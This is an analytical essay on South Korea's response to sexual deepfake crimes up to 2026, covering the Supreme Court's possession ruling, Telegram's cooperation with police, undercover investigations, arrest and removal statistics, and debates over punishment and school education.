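Many people already had false images on their phones when the amendment took effect. The Supreme Court of Korea (2026) considered their legal position in case 2026Do541, decided on 30 April 2026.

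The defendant had saved 195 false images between May 2019 and December 2020. The first combined the face of a female university classmate with a stranger's body. Investigators seized the images on 16 December 2024, two months after possessing such images became a crime. They also found 113 sexual recordings that the defendant had saved between 2014 and May 2020. The people shown in them had not agreed to their distribution. Possessing such recordings became a crime four days after the defendant saved the last one.

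The Gwangju High Court acquitted the defendant of both possession charges. It reasoned that someone who already had the files when the ban began would be guilty only if they did something new to keep or strengthen control of them, and that prosecutors had not proved any such act.

The Supreme Court disagreed. It defined possession as putting something under one's control and keeping it there. This makes possession a continuing offence, which lasts from the moment a person knowingly takes control of the material until that control ends. The court accepted that nobody could be punished for possessing false images before 16 October 2024, because possession was not yet a crime. But the defendant had also possessed them during the two months after that date, and that was enough for the offence without any new act.

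The judges overturned the High Court's entire judgment, including convictions on other charges, because the counts were legally connected. They sent the case back to Gwangju for a new decision. Their ruling settled the law but did not convict the defendant of possession.

The ruling meant that anyone who knowingly had false images had to delete them by 16 October. This seems fair even to someone who forgot to clear out an old phone, because people had almost three weeks after the vote to do it and the victim's interest in having the pictures deleted does not lessen over time. Viewing is different because it ends when the viewer closes the picture. By the court's reasoning, the new offence does not cover a man who only watched in the Inha University room before October 2024 and kept nothing.

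### Whether to punish viewers

The best argument for punishing viewers is that if enough of them stay away, there is less reason to make the pictures. Members of the rooms made fakes to trade them or to impress other members, and administrators used free pictures to attract customers. A possession offence also allows the police to act earlier. Jeon complained that under the old law a woman who knew that someone had a fake of her could do nothing until he distributed it, by which time the harm had spread.

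Removing the need to prove intent to distribute has a similar advantage. Previously, someone who made deepfakes could claim the pictures were only for himself, and investigators who found them on his phone had to prove otherwise.

Viewing is much harder to prove than possession. The charges in 2026Do541 rested on files that investigators had found on the defendant's devices. Someone who scrolls through a room without saving anything may leave little evidence, and a membership list does not show which pictures he opened. Possession can also be hard to prove, because a messaging app can save pictures automatically, and a file on a phone does not prove that its owner wanted it or even saw it. Knowledge therefore still matters, whether or not the statute uses the word. Convictions for viewing alone are hard to find, and prosecutors may end up using the offence mostly to supplement more serious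 charges.

A second objection is that the law goes too far. Since October 2024, a person who makes a fake and never shows it to anyone has faced the same seven-year maximum as one who sends it to the victim's whole school, though sending it does far more harm. Judges can give the private maker a lighter sentence, and his fake could still leak or be stolen, but parliament could have set a lower maximum for him.

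The phrase "sexual desire or shame" also leaves judges a lot of room for interpretation. Jeon recalls a case under the law on secret filming, which uses the same words. An appeal court acquitted a man who had filmed a woman in leggings on a bus, because she had described feeling disgusted and angry, which the judges did not regard as sexual shame. The Supreme Court overturned the acquittal, explaining that such shame can take the form of anger, fear or humiliation. Campaigners see the phrase as too narrow. Kim Yeo-jin said it leads officials to ask how obscene a picture is instead of what was done to the woman. A working group that includes the justice ministry and victims' organisations was discussing changes to the Act's terminology in 2026.

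The hardest objection to answer is that a broad offence with a low threshold will catch many schoolboys, some of whom did no more than look. Of the 318 suspects police had arrested in 2024 by the time of the Hyehwa rally, 251 were teenagers. Ji Hye-bok said that nine in ten young people who commit digital sex crimes do not realise they are committing a crime. If so, education would do more good than a longer maximum sentence. Baek and Park, however, conclude from the ministry's survey that teenagers do know these acts are crimes and hurt people, and that lessons should concentrate on how bystanders can help. But pupils answering a survey after months of news coverage may be better informed than the boys who joined the rooms earlier.

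Most of the pupils supported both education and punishment. When asked what would prevent these crimes, 85.5% named education and greater awareness, and 79.8% named quick and certain punishment.

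## Policing, Telegram's cooperation and the figures up to 2026

Before 2024, the quick and certain punishment these pupils wanted was rare. Police closed or suspended 229 cases under Article 14-2 in 2021 and 144 in 2023, according to Minji Kim's *Shades of Deepfake, Digital Sex Crimes and Minor Protection*. They suspended 55 of the 2023 cases (38.2%), compared with 10.9% for all digital sex crimes. In 52 of those 55 cases, they could not trace the suspect.

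Police sent 71 of the 2023 cases to prosecutors, two of them with the suspect in custody. The English version of Kim's table mistranslates the status of the suspects in the other 69 as "imprisonment". The Korean original lists these suspects as not in custody.

Telegram users appear to one another under names they choose. Only the company holds the phone number behind an account and the IP address, which identifies the user's internet connection. With an IP address, Korean police can ask a Korean internet provider whose connection it was. Without one, they had to rely on the suspect making a mistake, or on someone like Won Eun-ji, who spent two years luring a suspect to a meeting. Telegram has its headquarters in Dubai, where Korean warrants have no force, and police complained that it ignored their requests.

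### Telegram begins to cooperate

French police arrested Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, near Paris on 24 August 2024. Four days later, as the Korean crackdown began, French judges placed him under formal investigation. The allegations included refusing to give investigators information and complicity in spreading child sexual abuse images. On 2 September, a senior officer announced that Seoul police had opened their own inquiry into whether Telegram had abetted deepfake crimes.

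The next day, South Korea's media regulator announced that Telegram had apologised for misunderstandings, deleted 25 videos at the regulator's request and provided an email address for future requests. The number of videos was small, but the regulator had previously struggled to get any reply from Telegram.

Telegram made a more important change on 23 September, when Durov announced that it would give authorities the IP addresses and phone numbers of users who broke its rules, in response to valid legal requests. Its earlier policy had mentioned only terrorism suspects. The new policy applied worldwide, so Durov's arrest probably explains it better than the Seoul inquiry does. South Korean police began receiving user data that autumn and later said that Telegram was answering more than 95% of their requests.

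Police sent 26,697 data requests to foreign messaging services and platforms and received about 15,466 answers, or 58% (Jung Min-ho, 2026, *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace*). If the 95% figure for Telegram is right, either the other platforms answered far less often or the total includes requests from before Telegram changed its policy.

### Kim Nok-wan's ring

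Seoul police said the first data they ever received from Telegram helped them catch Kim Nok-wan, a 33-year-old who called himself Pastor. His ring, the Vigilantes, had operated since May 2020. He approached men who wanted deepfakes of women they knew, and women who had shown an interest in sex online. Once he had their personal details, he threatened to expose them.

A man who asked for a deepfake of a colleague gave Kim the means to blackmail him. Kim forced victims to send sexual images, and let some of them escape further abuse if they recruited others, who then came under the same pressure. He also raped girls he had blackmailed. When police announced his arrest in January 2025, they counted 234 victims of the ring, 159 of them minors. The Seoul Central District Court sentenced him to life in prison that November, a heavier sentence than Cho Ju-bin's 42 years.

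Most of this followed the Nth Room's method of coercion, with deepfakes used to lure victims. In *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes*, Moon (2025) describes four teenagers who did not need a deepfake. They falsely told victims that fake videos of them were already circulating, and used this to pressure them into making real ones. The teenagers produced 79 recordings in ten months.

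### Undercover powers and the Seoul police officer

Since September 2021, police had been able to work undercover on sex crimes involving minors, but not when the victims were adults, as most of those at Seoul National University were. Parliament extended the power to cases with adult victims on 14 November 2024, and the change took effect in June 2025.

Undercover officers need a superior's approval to conceal that they are police. They need a court's permission to adopt a false identity, which allows them to use false documents and buy or possess illegal material. In an emergency, they can start first and obtain the court's permission within 48 hours. Even with these powers, rooms that require pictures of a real woman for entry remain difficult to infiltrate.

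Police used these powers to run 377 undercover inquiries in the six months from 17 November 2025, 246% more than a year earlier, and caught 181 people, according to *성착취물 유포·시청 등 1506명 검거* (Jang, 2026). By the end of October 2026, the totals had reached 879 inquiries and 877 people caught. Arrests rose much faster than inquiries in the second half of the campaign, presumably because officers may spend months in a chat room before they can identify anyone.

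Jung Da-hyun (2026), in *Police officer arrested over AI-generated sexual deepfakes*, describes one such inquiry. In December 2025, police in Busan obtained court approval to enter a Telegram room where members were sharing sexual deepfakes. After several months, the undercover investigator identified a suspected distributor, a traffic officer at Dongdaemun Police Station in Seoul.

The search warrant concerned three deepfake images. When investigators examined the officer's phone and other belongings in August, they found about 5,600 images and videos, including about 2,600 deepfakes, 1,600 items of child sexual abuse material and 1,300 illegally filmed videos. They arrested him on 16 September 2026. Police allege that between March 2022 and July 2026 he used AI apps to make more than 400 deepfakes of people he knew, and that he secretly filmed women. He reportedly confessed.

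He had joined the force in April 2024, about two years after the alleged offences began. Police had reportedly investigated him for a similar offence before that, and prosecutors had suspended the indictment, meaning they chose not to put him on trial although they thought he had done it. The case is a good argument for the possession offence because investigators could at first connect him with the distribution of only three images, and most of what they later found on his devices may have been made by other people.

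### Whom the crackdowns caught

Police had caught 387 people for deepfake crimes in 2024 by late September, 80% of them teenagers, according to The Korea Times' *387 apprehended for deepfake sex crimes this year, 80% teenagers* (2024). A month later the total was 506. Of these, 411 were teenagers, and 78 were under 14, too young for criminal punishment.

Police caught 963 people in the seven-month crackdown, which ended on 31 March 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Police Arrest 963 for Deepfake Sexual Crimes*. They included 669 teenagers, 72 of them under 14. In the eight months before the crackdown, police had caught 267 people. Police also launched two campaigns against all online sex crimes. The first overlapped with the last five months of the deepfake crackdown, so the totals in the table can't be added together.

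| Campaign | Crimes covered | People caught | Detained | Teenagers among deepfake suspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 – March 2025 | Deepfakes | 963 | 59 | 69.5% |
| November 2024 – October 2025 | All online sex crimes | 3,557 | 221 | 61.8% |
| November 2025 – October 2026 | All online sex crimes | 3,430 | 148 | 59% |

News reports on the 2025 campaign say that 1,761 teenagers were caught for online sex crimes of any kind, or 47.6% of the total, but 1,761 is 49.5% of the total of 3,557. Lokmat Times' *S. Korea* (2025) carries the Yonhap news agency's figures for several age groups, which come to about 3,700 people with the over-fifties added. The 47.6% is correct for that larger number. Police may have counted some people twice in the age table because they had caught them in two separate cases.

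The 1,553 deepfake cases in the same campaign are those reported to police under Article 14-2, whether or not they were solved. Including deepfakes prosecuted under the law on minors raises the total to 1,827 cases, and police solved 1,462 of these and caught 1,438 people, according to Financial News' *Police Conduct Intensive Crackdown on Digital Sexual Violence* (2025). That 80% success rate is a great improvement on 2023, when police gave up on more than a third of cases because they had no suspect.

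Some of the teenagers had run sizeable operations. Moon mentions a 15-year-old boy who made and distributed 590 fake videos of female celebrities through three Telegram channels with more than 800 users. Others targeted schoolmates. In July 2026, police in southern Gyeonggi Province dealt with eight boys who had made and shared fakes of ten girls at their middle school, according to Seoul Shinmun's *같은 학교 여학생 사진으로 음란물 제작* (2026). Four were old enough for police to send their cases to prosecutors, and the other four went to a juvenile court.

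Cho Seung-no, who leads a cybercrime team in the Seoul police, said that many young suspects saw the pictures as entertainment to share with friends and did not realise that making them was a serious offence. In their report, Baek and Park find a darker motive in a spreading culture of flouting morality among people who grew up online. At a conference in November 2026, covered in Edaily's *가짜라 피해 없다?* (2026), speakers wanted offenders to attend programmes that would correct the belief that a fake picture does no harm. Each explanation may be true of different boys, but suspects have an obvious reason to tell police that they thought it was a joke.

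A man in his twenties advertised on social media from 2023 to February 2026, offering to turn customers' photos of people they knew into fake sexual videos for money. Police caught him and 112 buyers, all men, as Kim A-rin (2026) reports in *아동 성착취물 2000개가 PC 안에*.

Police totals cover arrests but not what happened in court. The known sentences range from one year for the man who harassed the Inha graduate to nine years for Park and life for Kim Nok-wan, but newspapers tend to follow the worst cases. A typical suspect is a teenager whom police have not detained. Prosecutors can send suspects aged 14 to 18 to a juvenile court instead of a criminal one, and judges there can order anything from counselling to two years in a juvenile institution. The seven-year maximum is therefore a poor guide to what most suspects face.

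### More abuse, more reports or more policing?

Reports of deepfake crimes rose too quickly in August 2024 for a change in offenders' behaviour to explain the increase. Police received 445 reports from January to 27 August, fewer than two a day. The daily average rose to 17.57 once the crackdown began and had fallen to 2.86 by late October, according to The Korea Times' *Police apprehend 506 suspects over deepfake sex crimes this year* (2024). Many of those who came forward that autumn must have been reporting older abuse or abuse they had only just discovered.

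After October 2024, a wider offence allowed police to arrest buyers and viewers of deepfakes, which they could not do before. The Korea Herald reports that police attributed the rise in arrests partly to this change and to AI tools that had made deepfakes easier to produce.

But there is good evidence that abuse was already growing. Between 2021 and 2023, police cases fell by 37%, while the number of deepfake items sent to the media regulator rose from 1,913 to 7,187. The victim support centre received 781 requests for help over deepfakes between 1 January and 25 August 2024, mostly before the national scandal. Of those victims, 288 were minors, 4.5 times as many as in 2022. The low police numbers before 2024 therefore reflect how few cases police were finding, and probably how few victims thought it worth reporting the abuse to them.

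Minji Kim reports that some underage victims also give up on a complaint when they learn that police rules require officers to notify their parents about an investigation. She wants the rule changed so that minors can have a guardian's help without being deterred from reporting.

In the first ten months of 2026, police recorded 1,176 deepfake crimes, 26% fewer than in the same months of 2025. They attributed the drop to tougher punishment and the government's response. But online sex crimes of all kinds stayed level at 4,411 over the same campaign year, because reports of secret filming and other illegal sexual videos rose.

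Kim A-rin's article also gives 1,168 deepfake cases for the whole campaign, which began in November 2025 and lasted almost a year. That is fewer than the 1,176 reported for just ten months of it, so the 1,176 probably includes deepfakes of minors that police otherwise file as child sexual exploitation material. Even 1,176 is about a quarter below the previous campaign's 1,553, so reported cases fell whichever count is used.

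The media regulator, however, received 17,378 deepfake items between January and August 2026, according to The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026). It received 15,808 in all of 2025 and 23,109 in 2024. Its monthly average in 2026 was about 65% higher than in 2025. These figures count pieces of content, not victims, so one prolific uploader or one celebrity can account for hundreds of items. Police and other agencies have also been looking for more such content.

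Both sets of figures can therefore be right, and neither measures how many people make deepfakes. Most likely, abuse grew quickly before 2024, and victims' reports and police work caught up with it that autumn. The fall in 2026 may be real, but I would not rely much on a single year of police reports when the regulator's caseload was growing.

### Victims and removals

The victim support centre helped 10,637 people in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2020, according to Jung Min-ho's *Inside AI-powered fight against digital sex crimes* (2026). Of these, 3,052 were 19 or younger, compared with 111 in 2018 (Jung, *Digital sex crimes against minors in Korea rise nearly 30-fold*, 2026). These totals cover every kind of digital sex crime, and the centre was new in 2018, so part of the nearly thirtyfold rise must come from people learning that it existed.

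The centre mostly asks websites to remove pictures, and 28.5% of its requests in 2025 went unfulfilled. At least 95.5% of the sites it could locate were hosted abroad. Kim Byung-joon of the media regulator said at an Amnesty International forum in August 2026 that overseas sites rarely comply and that his agency has no practical way to force them to.

In these cases the regulator asks Korean internet providers to block access. The picture stays on the foreign server, where people abroad can still see it. People in South Korea may also still reach it through other servers, including networks that keep copies of a site's content around the world. Blocking reduces the number of viewers, but others can still download the picture and post it again.

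The centre now uses AI to search for suspected child sexual exploitation material and prepare removal requests for staff to check. Each worker handles an average of 202.1 cases a day, up from 20.8. This helps with the volume, but it doesn't make hosts comply with the requests.

Arresting site operators does more. In the 2026 campaign, police caught 38 alleged operators and shut down about 70 sites or destroyed their original videos. Police also hope to use the US Take It Down Act, which since May 2026 has required platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. The law could help when an American company hosts the images, but much less when the host is in a country with no such law.

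### A treaty and school lessons

Cho Seung-no urged South Korea to join the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a Council of Europe treaty that helps police obtain evidence from other countries. Members must be able to preserve computer data quickly at one another's request, before a company deletes it, and must keep a contact point open around the clock. In 2023 the Council invited South Korea to join, but South Korea has not yet done so. Police also want liaison offices, or "Korean desks", in the countries where the major platforms are based.

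The treaty would be most useful with companies in member states such as the United States. It would have helped little with Telegram, because the United Arab Emirates was not a member when South Korea received its invitation. Police also couldn't use it to obtain records that a company never collected. But more than 11,000 unanswered data requests are a strong reason to join, and police could still press companies directly.

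The case for school education rests mainly on the suspects' ages. No criminal sentence can deter a 13-year-old who knows he is too young to receive one, and a boy who thinks of a fake as a joke is unlikely to look up the penalty. School police officers already give talks, and the national police plan more, along with online material for teenagers. The teenage share of deepfake suspects has fallen since 2024, but this is weak evidence that lessons work because police have also pursued more adult buyers and site operators. A better test would be to compare schools that received different lessons and later ask pupils what they did when a classmate showed them a fake.
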